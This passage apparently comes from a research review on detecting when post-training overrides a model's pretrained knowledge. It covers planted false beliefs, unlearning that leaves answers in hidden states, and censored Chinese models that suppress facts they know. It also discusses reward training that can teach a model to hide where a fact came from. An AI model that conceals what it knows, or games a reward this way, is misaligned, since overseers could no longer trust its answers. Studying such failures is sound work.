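A model might give false answers consistently while still representing them as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of the edited 70B model as it read 200 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, some paired with the right answer and some with a wrong one. They then applied the probes to the planted claims, and counted a claim as believed only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the corresponding true statement false. Both prompting and document training reversed the labels for most claims other than the egregious ones.

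Prompting passed this test because the probe classified the prompted models' claims as true, even though the models abandoned those claims under pressure. This is a reason for caution, since a probe trained on general knowledge can evidently miss a difference that appears as soon as someone argues with the model.

The researchers therefore made a harder test. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 untrained subjects. They then trained probes to find a single direction in the model's internal activity that separated true from false. Each probe was trained on 59 of the subjects and tested on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. Of those planted by training on documents, they missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

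The true claims were meant to stop the probes from learning to recognise synthetic training, but other clues may have remained. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. A probe could use this difference to separate planted claims from real knowledge even if the model believed both, so successful detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the planted claims.

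### Supplying the false fact in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed in the tags before it. They tested the model on facts it had never seen in training.

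A response counted towards the belief rate if it acted on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning attributed the fact to the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. These rates may include some answers that did cite the prompt, since the paper elsewhere gives about 0.54 for 100 facts and 0.76 for 4,000 when it counts only answers that did not.

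These rates give a rough idea of how consistency changes as such training gets stronger. If every fact behaved alike, the variance p(1 − p) would rise from 0.08 to 0.23 and then fall to 0.12, as theory predicts for an override of growing strength. But an average of 0.65 could also mean that the model always accepted 65% of the facts and never accepted the rest, in which case repeating any one question would show no variation.

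Some beliefs were much shallower than the headline rate suggests. The model was more likely to back down in an argument than models trained on documents about a single fact. Results for the larger Qwen3.6-27B were even less encouraging. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 supplied facts, it followed them about 90% of the time. But it followed them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief was open compliance with the prompt.

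### Counting words for "false"

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its last step converts the final layer's state into a score for every token. The logit lens, an older technique, applies that last step to an earlier layer's state to see which tokens score highest. The Jacobian lens improves on this by first applying a linear map that approximates how a change in the earlier state would affect the final one.

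At each layer, the researchers counted how many of the lens's ten highest-ranked words were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". They averaged this number over tokens and facts to get a falsity count. They reasoned that a model that repeats a statement while treating it as false should have a higher count than one that accepts it.

As expected, the count for the original Qwen3-8B averaged 0.534 across the middle layers just after the model had read a false fact in the tags, and 0.007 after a true one. A model trained on documents about one false fact scored 0.006 on that fact and 0.324 on false facts from other models' training. The model trained to accept facts in the prompt scored 0.013 on false facts and 0.010 on true ones, so the lens showed almost no difference.

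This is evidence against hidden disbelief, but a low count could have other causes. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tags, the count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones. Training had therefore lowered the count even where the model was not supposed to accept the statement. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the drop. The training documents might explain it, because an editing step had removed hedging and any allusion to the true facts. The model may have learned from them that words such as "false" rarely follow the tags. The lens shows which words a state points towards, so it could pick up this pattern without measuring belief.

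The count was also a mixed predictor of the models' behavior. Across 80 facts, the original model still asserted the false version after two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. But within the trained model, the count was not clearly related to which facts survived the rebuttals (a rank correlation of 0.03). After further training, the correlation was −0.37, meaning that facts with higher counts tended to survive less often.

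That further training used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning its prompt. A response received a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never named the prompt as a source, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate is defined in almost the same way. A model can earn the reward either by believing the fact or by learning not to say where the fact came from, so a high belief rate after this training doesn't distinguish between the two.

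Earlier attempts show that this is a practical worry. In one failed run, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 1.0. In another, 17% of the responses that earned the reward were not genuine cases of belief. Sutradhar and Roger reduced the problem by testing on different kinds of questions from those used in training. They also never included the lens count in the reward. They still warn that the final belief rates may overstate how deeply the model believes.

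These runs also show how far real training can be from the theoretical optimum. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped the model from acquiring the belief at all. With a reward difference of 1, the formula for the optimum gives a scaled margin of 100, which predicts a complete override. The comparison is rough because the algorithm rescales rewards, but the gap is still large.

### Sampling for knowledge that training removed

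Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge, such as private details, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons. Developers usually check the result by taking the model's most likely answer to each question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Leak@k* that this check misses rare answers, and proposed a measure based on repeated sampling.

Suppose that each response gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the supposedly forgotten answer it contains. The measure is the expected score of the worst of k responses,

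leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

If responses are simply right or wrong, this is the chance of seeing at least one right answer in k attempts. The obvious way to estimate it is to take k samples and record the highest score, but that gives a noisy result. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n larger than k, and count the number c that leak. Their estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

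where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no leak. Every batch is a fair sample of k responses, so the average over all of them is unbiased, and it wastes none of the data. For graded scores, the same formula gives the chance of exceeding each threshold between 0 and 1, and integrating over the thresholds gives leak@k.

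For example, if two of 200 responses leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak in 64 attempts is 1 − (136 × 135)/(200 × 199), or 54%. A simpler calculation assumes a 1% leak rate and gives 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, but this method underestimates the chance on average.

Reisizadeh and colleagues took 200 samples per question on three benchmarks. One of them, TOFU, contains questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers started with a small Llama model trained on all 200 authors and applied several unlearning methods to make it forget 20 of them. They also tested a model retrained without the material about those 20. The table gives some of the results at temperature 1, scored by an automatic check of whether each response implied the correct answer.

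| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

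Drawing more samples produced correct answers to many more questions. The model unlearned with LoUK, for instance, was right about 5% of the time with one sample, but gave at least one correct answer to 60% of questions with 128 samples.

The second benchmark, MUSE-News, consists of questions about BBC news stories, and answers are scored by how many of the right keywords they contain. NPO, a method that trains the model against the answers it should forget, reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.23 with one sample. With 64 samples, the unlearned model scored 0.90, close to the original model's 0.94.

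Leakage also depends on top-p, a sampling setting that restricts each draw to the most likely tokens, added in order until their combined probability reaches p. On TOFU, with top-p at 0.2, leakage hardly increased with more samples even at temperature 1, because the low setting excluded the unlikely tokens that begin a rare answer. Consistent answers in that case would mostly reflect the sampling setting rather than the model.

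### A model that had never seen the answer

One MUSE question asked which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. The retrained model had never trained on the article, and its most likely output was a meaningless string of codes, but one of its 64 samples correctly gave 669. It may have guessed, since 669 is an unsurprising replacement for 666. Either way, one correct answer in 64 could not show that unlearning had left the article's content behind.

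The TOFU results show the same thing on a larger scale. The authors in TOFU are invented, so the retrained model, which never trained on their profiles, had nothing to remember about them. Its leak@64 was still 0.565, higher than that of BLUR-NPO or LoUK. Counting correct answers in 64 samples would have suggested that those two unlearned models knew less about the authors than the retrained model did.

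How the retrained model's correct answers were spread across questions also suggests guessing. The model was right 16.9% of the time with one sample, but it missed many questions in all 64 attempts. If every question had been equally easy to guess, it would almost certainly have got each one right at least once. Some answers must therefore have been easy to guess from the question, while others were nearly impossible.

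Comparing the two models question by question would therefore be more informative than comparing averages. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, an invented author called Ji-Yeon Park writes books about leadership. Even the retrained model's worst response in 128 samples named psychology, while the models unlearned with NPO and BLUR-NPO both produced an answer mentioning leadership. This is better evidence of surviving knowledge than the bus route, although one case could still be luck.

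Unusually few correct answers can also be a sign that a model has retained knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that repeatedly samples the model during unlearning, picks out the responses that leak, and trains against them. After 128 samples its leak rate was 0.041, far below the retrained model's 0.622. A model that had truly forgotten should guess correctly about as often as one that never knew. RULE's model gave the right answer much less often than that, which could mean that it still held information about what to avoid. This is also another case of training against the measure, so the low leak rate doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

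Another difficulty in applying these results to overrides is that on TOFU and MUSE, the knowledge to be forgotten came from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Only the third benchmark, WMDP, which tests hazardous biology, set post-training against knowledge from pretraining. Reisizadeh and colleagues had no retrained model for it. One method, RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representations, leaked little when sampling stayed close to the most likely tokens, but clearly more as samples accumulated under looser settings.

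Some of the WMDP results came from four-option multiple-choice questions, where a model guessing at random would have about a 99% chance of picking the right option at least once in 16 attempts. Free-form answers showed the same trend for RMU, so the result doesn't depend on multiple choice alone. NPO showed no such increase, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model's free-form answers were gibberish. The model's multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26%, close to chance.

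### Answers left in hidden states

A model that never states the forgotten answer may still contain it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen. A model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix to produce a score for each token. If moving the state in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. Information stored along that direction would not show up in the output, however many samples someone took.

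They prove a more general version for directions that affect the scores only slightly. Let μ be the part of the state that depends on the secret, and let ε be the direction's largest effect on the scores, after subtracting any shift common to all of them. The next token contains at most ε² times the variance of μ in information about the secret. The state's information about the secret has a lower bound that depends on how far μ stands out from random noise, but not on ε. The output can therefore reveal almost nothing about the secret while the state still contains a lot of information about it. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that unlearning produces one.

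To look for real cases, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer to write out answers from the internal state. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested them on the rest. One MUSE question was when Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. Across all three benchmarks, decoders often recovered more of the forgotten material than appeared in the models' output. They also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from models unlearned with RMU, which had earlier done well against simpler linear probes.

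The experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns the final internal state and much of the recovered information came from earlier layers. They also lack the retrained-model control that mattered for sampling. On TOFU, the training and test questions concerned the same 20 authors, so a decoder could have learned enough about each author from the training questions to guess some of the held-out answers. Running the same decoders on a retrained model would show how often this happens.

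Reisizadeh and colleagues also have evidence from fine-tuning. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten news articles, the NPO model's score for reproducing their text rose from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. With their own method, PARS, which trains a model to defeat the decoders, the score after the same fine-tuning was 26.8. When sampled on TOFU, however, the PARS model did hardly better than the NPO model, with a leak@64 of 0.74 compared with 0.76.

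The idea that models only pretend to forget appeared a little earlier, in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to output "forgot" when a question concerned something marked in the prompt. For example, when asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, a model had to output "forgot" if the prompt marked Paris but answer normally if it marked Japan. Using the logit lens, the researchers found "Paris" in the middle layers in both cases. When Paris was marked, the prediction switched to "forgot" only at the end of the network.

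A model trained this way had to keep the answer because it needed it whenever the prompt marked something else. The result may therefore be weak evidence about training meant to erase an answer permanently. The averages were also weaker than the Eiffel Tower example suggests. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers in which the lens ranked the correct answer first, and the scores for the main method ranged from 0.02 to 0.35. Training only the last layer often gave a score of zero, even though it could not have removed anything from the earlier layers, so a zero does not prove that the answer is gone.

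### Why natural conflicts may be harder to find

When researchers plant a conflict, they know which questions it affects, so they can measure how often a test misses an override and how often it flags a question that has none. They can also vary the amount of training and see how the signs of conflict change. To test inconsistency as a sign, they could ask each model with a planted conflict the same questions many times, and do the same with equally difficult questions that training left alone. The main results from Slocum and colleagues don't settle whether inconsistency reveals a planted conflict, because they are average rates of false answers and leave out responses that the judge found ambiguous. Some of those responses might be the mixed answers that a test for inconsistency needs to count.

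But a test that works on planted conflicts may do worse on natural ones, because training on a single subject tends to bias a model toward that subject. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often led it to name the planted claim. Models also brought up their claims when answering distantly related questions. Even when a small Qwen model processed unrelated web text, the difference between its internal activity before and after training pointed to the planted subject. Mixing in ordinary web pages and adding a special tag to the documents reduced these effects, though the final models still mentioned their subjects somewhat more than the original models did.

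Commercial post-training covers so many subjects that a single override may not stand out in this way. An outside tester may also lack a base model for comparison, a copy trained without the override, or an agreed true answer, and each gap would make a natural conflict harder to identify.

Natural conflicts could be easier to detect than planted ones because the new answers may have less support. The planted beliefs that survived best were trained in with thousands of documents, which gave the model reasons, background and consequences. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain questions or repeat an official line may supply none of that. The result could be more like a directly edited model, which has the new answer but lacks the related facts that would support it. Testers could check this on censored models if they can establish what those models learned before the censorship.

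## Base models and their post-trained versions compared

When researchers plant a conflict through fine-tuning, they can compare the model's outputs with its original ones. They can make a similar comparison for many open models, because the developer has released the base model alongside the post-trained version. If post-training causes a model's inconsistency on some question, the base model's outputs on that question should be more consistent.

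### An early test on questions of value

Moore, Deshpande and Yang ran an early test of this kind in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese on more than 300 topics, from euthanasia and nuclear power to Thanksgiving. They measured four kinds of consistency: across rewordings of one question, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across translations. Several of their chat models, including Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B, had base versions for comparison.

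For multiple-choice questions, they read off the probability of each option letter instead of sampling answers. To compare two sets of probabilities P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical. Unlike the KL divergence, it gives the same result in either order and never becomes infinite. For a group of questions, they found the probabilities at the centre of the group and averaged the distances from that centre. A model that gave the same probabilities every time would score 0, and one that kept switching between certain support and certain opposition would score about 0.46.

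On related questions about American topics, Llama 3's base model had an average inconsistency score of 0.12 and its chat version 0.19, about 60% higher. The base model's scores also varied less by topic, from 0.07 to 0.20, compared with 0 to 0.45 for the chat version. A group of 84 people averaged 0.29, though they could only answer yes or no, which raises the score. For reworded questions, the paper's chart marks Llama 3 as an exception, with a chat version more consistent than its base model, but a sentence in the text reports the opposite.

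Llama 3's chat version had an inconsistency score of about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, compared with about 0.2 and 0.1 for the base model. The questions themselves may explain much of this pattern, which looks like an override that affects only some subjects. On women's rights, "yes" counts as support in all four questions. On euthanasia, "yes" counts as support when the question is whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, but as opposition when it is whether people could misuse a law allowing it. Many people believe both. A model that confidently said yes to everything would score 0 on women's rights and about 0.45 on euthanasia, close to the chat version's scores. Moore and colleagues found a bias towards "yes" in their models. They report that keeping only the questions where "yes" means support changed overall consistency very little, but this may not hold for euthanasia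 in particular.

These questions also have no correct answer that a model could have learned in pretraining. At most, the comparison shows that post-training can make a model's opinions less consistent, not that it has overridden any knowledge.

### Were the base models just undecided?

A model that gives support and opposition 50% each on every question also scores a perfect 0, because its probabilities never change. Moore and colleagues chose this measure deliberately to distinguish a model that is always unsure from one that confidently gives opposite answers. But this complicates the search for overrides, because a base model can look consistent without favouring any answer.

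The maximum score of 0.46 is consistent with using the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. On that scale, a model that alternated between 67% and 33% support would score about 0.12, the average for Llama 3 base, even though its favoured answer changed every time. A model that alternated between 76% and 24% would score 0.19, the chat version's average. The chat version's higher average could therefore come entirely from greater confidence in answers that change just as often.

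In the experiment, the models put most of their probability on the option letters, but this doesn't show how evenly they divided it between the letters. The base models also needed an example before they would answer in the right format, and that example ("Is this a question?", answered "yes") might have influenced their later answers.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measured how much models' answer probabilities changed when a sentence was reworded. Most of the models with only pretraining changed little, with a KL divergence below 0.15, while the instruction-tuned Dolly models changed by more than 1.0. This agrees with the earlier result. But a Qwen base model changed by more than 0.5, and it was also the only model that ranked the options in much the same order across wordings. Its rank correlation was above 0.73, while the average for the others was below 0.2. Flat probabilities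 would produce both small changes and a nearly random ranking, so some of the base models that looked stable probably had no settled answer.

### Evidence that models accept about one group and not another

The VETO benchmark avoids this problem because its questions have correct answers. Deng, Feng and colleagues (*The Wrong Kind of Right*, 2026) built it from BBQ, a test of social bias. It contains 2,032 pairs of short passages, each followed by a yes-or-no question. In one passage, a transgender woman and a man both offer to babysit, and the parents distrust the woman because she has been a bad influence on their children. Asked whether the woman is untrustworthy with kids, GPT-5.5 said no and warned against generalising from gender identity. In the paired passage, which swaps the two people, it said that the man was untrustworthy. The evidence is the same in both passages, and the expected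 answer is always yes.

Deng and colleagues call this failure misfired alignment. They measure how often a model gets the stereotype-related version of a question wrong when it gets the other version right. The rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9% across 25 models. Seven people who answered 512 of the questions had a rate of 0%.

However, a model that makes careless mistakes will sometimes fail only one version of a pair, and about half the time it will be the stereotype-related one. It is therefore useful to compare how often the model makes the reverse error, accepting the evidence about the stereotyped group but not about the other group. The paper calls this the bias rate.

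| Model | Fails only on the stereotyped group | Fails only on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 18.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rate, but this is not evidence of an override because the model made the opposite error even more often. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are much better evidence, since both models rejected evidence about the stereotyped group about three times as often as evidence about the other group. At least seven models rejected evidence about the stereotyped group significantly more often, and six did the reverse.

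Most wrong answers didn't depend on the group. GPT-5.4 answered only 60.5% of the stereotype-related questions and 68.7% of the others correctly, so it often said no to both. That could reflect a strict reading of the passages, some of which show only that somebody distrusts a person. People still answered yes, and matched the benchmark's answers 97.5% of the time.

The researchers also tried to provoke the failure by adding the sentence "It is not okay to assume [group] [stereotype]" before the stereotype-related version. The failure rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 2.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. This shows that a moral cue can outweigh plain evidence, particularly in small models. The result is weaker evidence about where the behaviour comes from. Only one version of each pair received the extra sentence, so a model that treated it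 as a hint to answer no would show the same rise. A base model might also do this, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Answers that change in the last layers

Deng and colleagues used the logit lens to track which answer three open models favoured at each layer. For each model, they took 30 pairs from the priming experiment that it had failed and 30 that it had answered correctly. A middle layer favoured "yes" before the final layer produced "no" in 87% of failures in Llama-3.1-8B, 50% in Mistral-7B and 97% in Gemma-3-27B. This happened in none of the correctly answered pairs.

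The controls were certain to show zero switches, because the researchers counted a switch only when the final answer was "no", and the final answer in every control pair was "yes". A better control would be a set of questions whose correct answer is "no". If the middle layers often lean towards "yes" on those too, the switch is a normal part of how the model produces a "no".

A second experiment is more persuasive. The researchers identified the attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, whose effects differed most between the base and post-trained versions of each model. Switching off the top ten corrected 83% of the failures in Llama and 80% in Mistral, while at least 97% of the control answers stayed correct. In Gemma, it corrected only 17%. In Llama and Mistral, then, a few components were shifting answers away from the evidence, although the prompts included a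 sentence telling the model not to make the assumption.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions should show whether post-training introduced this behaviour. The misfire rate rose from 1.3% in the Llama-3.1-8B base model to 6.2% in the instruction-tuned version, and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma-3-27B. In Mistral it fell from 12.3% to 5.7%, but Deng and colleagues treat that result as inconclusive because the base model answered "no" to 78.4% of the ordinary questions and was evidently bad at the task.

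The Llama result has a similar problem in the other direction. Llama base got 98.4% of the ordinary questions right, but it could have done that by saying "yes" to nearly everything, since "yes" is always the correct answer to those questions. The instruction-tuned version got 67.9% right on both kinds of question, and both of its error rates were 6.2%. Post-training clearly made Llama say "no" more often, but there is no sign that the increase was larger for stereotyped groups. Gemma's error rates, 6.3% and 4.4%, did not differ significantly either. Qwen2.5-72B would be a better test because it shows a clear imbalance and Alibaba has published its base model.

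### When post-training makes answers more alike

Researchers compare base models with their post-trained versions to find cases where post-training makes answers less consistent. Post-training usually makes answers more consistent, which makes overrides of pretrained knowledge harder to find.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The two finished versions, Think (which reasons before it answers) and Instruct, kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. Their vocabulary didn't shrink in the same way, so they used varied words to say much the same thing.

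Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the loss of diversity in Think, which was trained on the outputs of just two other models. Instruct was trained on a wider range of sources and lost more in the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the diversity. Their training had no KL penalty, so in theory it should have ended in a single highest-scoring answer, but it stopped well short of that.

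For Think, the loss was largest on PRISM (78%), which covers contested topics, and TruthfulQA (79%), which tests common misconceptions. An override would matter on both. On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking the single most likely one. The samples often agreed on the misconception, so their agreement didn't guarantee that an answer was true.

Answers can be similar in meaning and still contradict each other. On PRISM, Think's answers had become similar overall, but a separate test of whether one answer implies or contradicts another found more contradictions than agreements. Measuring only the similarity of the texts would have missed these contradictions. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions were different legitimate viewpoints or incoherence.

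Post-trained models tend to give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 open-ended prompts and four rewordings of each, collecting 20 responses per model to each wording. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to different wordings. Rewording added only a little variety, which is discouraging for attempts to bring out hidden answers this way. However, the prompts were not chosen to cover subjects where training might have changed the answer.

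Training on data that favour one side can also make a model's answers more uniform than the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They varied the share of examples that took each side. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly favoured the majority side more strongly than the examples did. Models that reasoned first stayed closer to the proportions in the examples.

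The same experiments suggest that trying to change a model's answers might reveal a hidden override. Liu and colleagues trained models in stages and then tried to change their answers with five interventions, some applied while the model was answering and others that altered its weights. Among models that ended up Republican after two stages of training, those that had leaned Republican since the first stage changed 0% to 20% of their answers, depending on the intervention, while those that had started out neutral changed 2% to 36%. Models were also less stable if a later stage had reversed their preference. The comparison is imperfect because a wide range of scores counted as "Republican", so models that started out neutral may have ended up with weaker preferences. Both stages also came after pretraining, so the experiment does not test how strongly pretrained knowledge persists.

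### Quality control and merged answers

Post-training can make a model's answers less diverse without losing information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the loss in diversity comes from two harmless changes. Post-training removes bad answers, and it merges the content of several short answers into one long one. In their example, a question about which medicine to take for a cold, five samples from a base model included advice about painkillers, advice about rest and a useless block of code. One response from the chat model covered nearly all the useful points.

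The test compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 yes-or-no questions about disputed subjects and 50 open-ended questions. GPT-4 judged how much of each base response the chat response also covered, and how helpful the base response was. Base responses that included something the chat model left out usually scored low for helpfulness. On the disputed questions, the base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides and was much more consistent across samples.

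If this is right, resampling variance can fall without any loss of knowledge, because the disagreement that used to appear between answers now appears within each one, and a tester would have to look for it there. A response that presents both sides does not contradict itself, but it could still hide that fine-tuning has overridden pretrained knowledge, if the base model clearly favoured one side and the evidence supports that side.

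Lake and colleagues found no sign that post-training systematically suppressed particular viewpoints in their data, but their method might have missed such suppression. GPT-4, which rated the answers, has itself been post-trained, so it could rate an answer as unhelpful for the same reasons that a developer trained a model not to give it. The study also covered only small models and questions on which reasonable people disagree.

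Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control explanation on tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If post-training had only removed mistakes, the correct answers should have been as varied as before. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. They conclude that post-training both removes mistakes and makes correct answers less varied, in proportions that depend on the task.

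This correction doesn't directly apply to overrides, because it needs an answer key. If the key came from the developer's own view of what the model should say, a true answer that fine-tuning had suppressed would count as an error, and removing it would look like quality control.

### Measuring two changes at once

A better test would put the same question to both models many times and record both how much the variance changed and whether the favoured answer changed, since neither is enough alone. Suppose a base model gives one answer to a factual question 80% of the time. The table shows four possible effects of post-training on that answer, where the scaled margin m measures how strongly post-training pushes against it.

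| Share giving the base model's answer | Variance | m | Favoured answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (base model) | 0.16 | 0 | – | – |
| 95% | 0.05 | −1.6 | Same | Training reinforced the answer |
| 60% | 0.24 | 1.0 | Same | Training weakened it |
| 30% | 0.21 | 2.2 | Changed | Partial override |
| 1% | 0.01 | 6.0 | Changed | Nearly complete override |

Variance alone can't distinguish cases where fine-tuning reinforced the base model's answer from cases where it almost completely overrode it. Comparing the answers each model favours would separate these cases, but on its own it would miss those where fine-tuning worked against the model's pretrained knowledge and weakened its preferred answer without replacing it.

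*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models 550 questions on 11 subjects, sampled five answers to each, and repeated this at intervals during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions most, and did so quickly. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the share of supporting answers by 15 points. Later preference training usually changed positions much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets tend to express similar values.

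Bhatia and colleagues averaged the positions over all the answers on a subject, which shows the direction a model moved but not whether its answers to any one question became more varied. The five samples per question could also be used to estimate that variance, but five is very few. If a model takes a given position in 50% of its answers, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five samples and 5 with a hundred. The thesis *Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models* keeps the two measurements apart by charting changes of answer separately from the confidence of stable and unstable answers in base and instruct models.

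The earlier studies suggest several precautions. Since post-training narrows answers in general, the tester needs control questions that are equally difficult but whose answers nobody had a reason to influence. "Yes" should be the right answer to about half the questions, unlike in VETO. The base model must also be able to do the task, or the result will be as hard to interpret as Mistral's.

The two models also need to answer in the same form. Testers usually get a base model to do this by giving it example answers first, which can change the result. When Lake and colleagues showed Llama 2 base a few worked examples, its positions on disputed questions became more consistent, although the model itself hadn't changed. A tester could run the base model with and without examples, taken from unrelated subjects so that they don't give away an answer. Any difference between those two runs comes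 from the format, and only the remaining difference between the base and post-trained models can count as an effect of post-training.

Outsiders cannot compare the base and post-trained versions of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, which show some of the clearest imbalances on VETO, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models.

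## Censored models that sometimes tell the truth

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, including some they have trained to avoid or distort certain political subjects. The developers did not add this censorship for an experiment, and anyone with the hardware can question the models as often as they like.

Chinese regulations help explain the training. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a report by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, a developer needs official approval before releasing a chatbot to the public. It has to submit 2,000 test questions on risky subjects, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make a model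 respond consistently to questions like those in the test, and less reason to worry about unusual ones.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. These gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality can't fully explain them. But a refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer, so it is much better evidence of suppressed knowledge when a model gives the official answer on one attempt and the true one on the next.

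### Ninety questions and over 1,500 facts

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, collected questions that censored models tend to answer falsely. They chose 12 subjects, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each. They put every question to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B five times, had GPT-4.1 rate the answers for accuracy, and kept the 100 questions with the lowest average ratings. They used 10 to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them.

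To make an answer key, the researchers took 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and split them into individual claims. They dropped duplicates and any claim that appeared fewer than three times, then had Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts. One is that Liu Xiaobo was one of the main drafters of Charter 08, a call for democratic freedoms in China.

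Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, then answered each question ten times at temperature 1. Gemini 3 Flash gave each response an honesty score from 0 to 100 and marked each fact as stated, omitted or contradicted. Separating omissions from contradictions is useful because a short answer can leave out most of the facts without including anything false.

The models sometimes switched between false and true answers. Qwen3 usually gave falsehoods about the Uyghurs, and one response claimed the government had always been committed to protecting their culture. Occasionally it answered truthfully and included facts from the key. Casademunt and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge and learned in training to suppress it.

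### What repeated questions brought out

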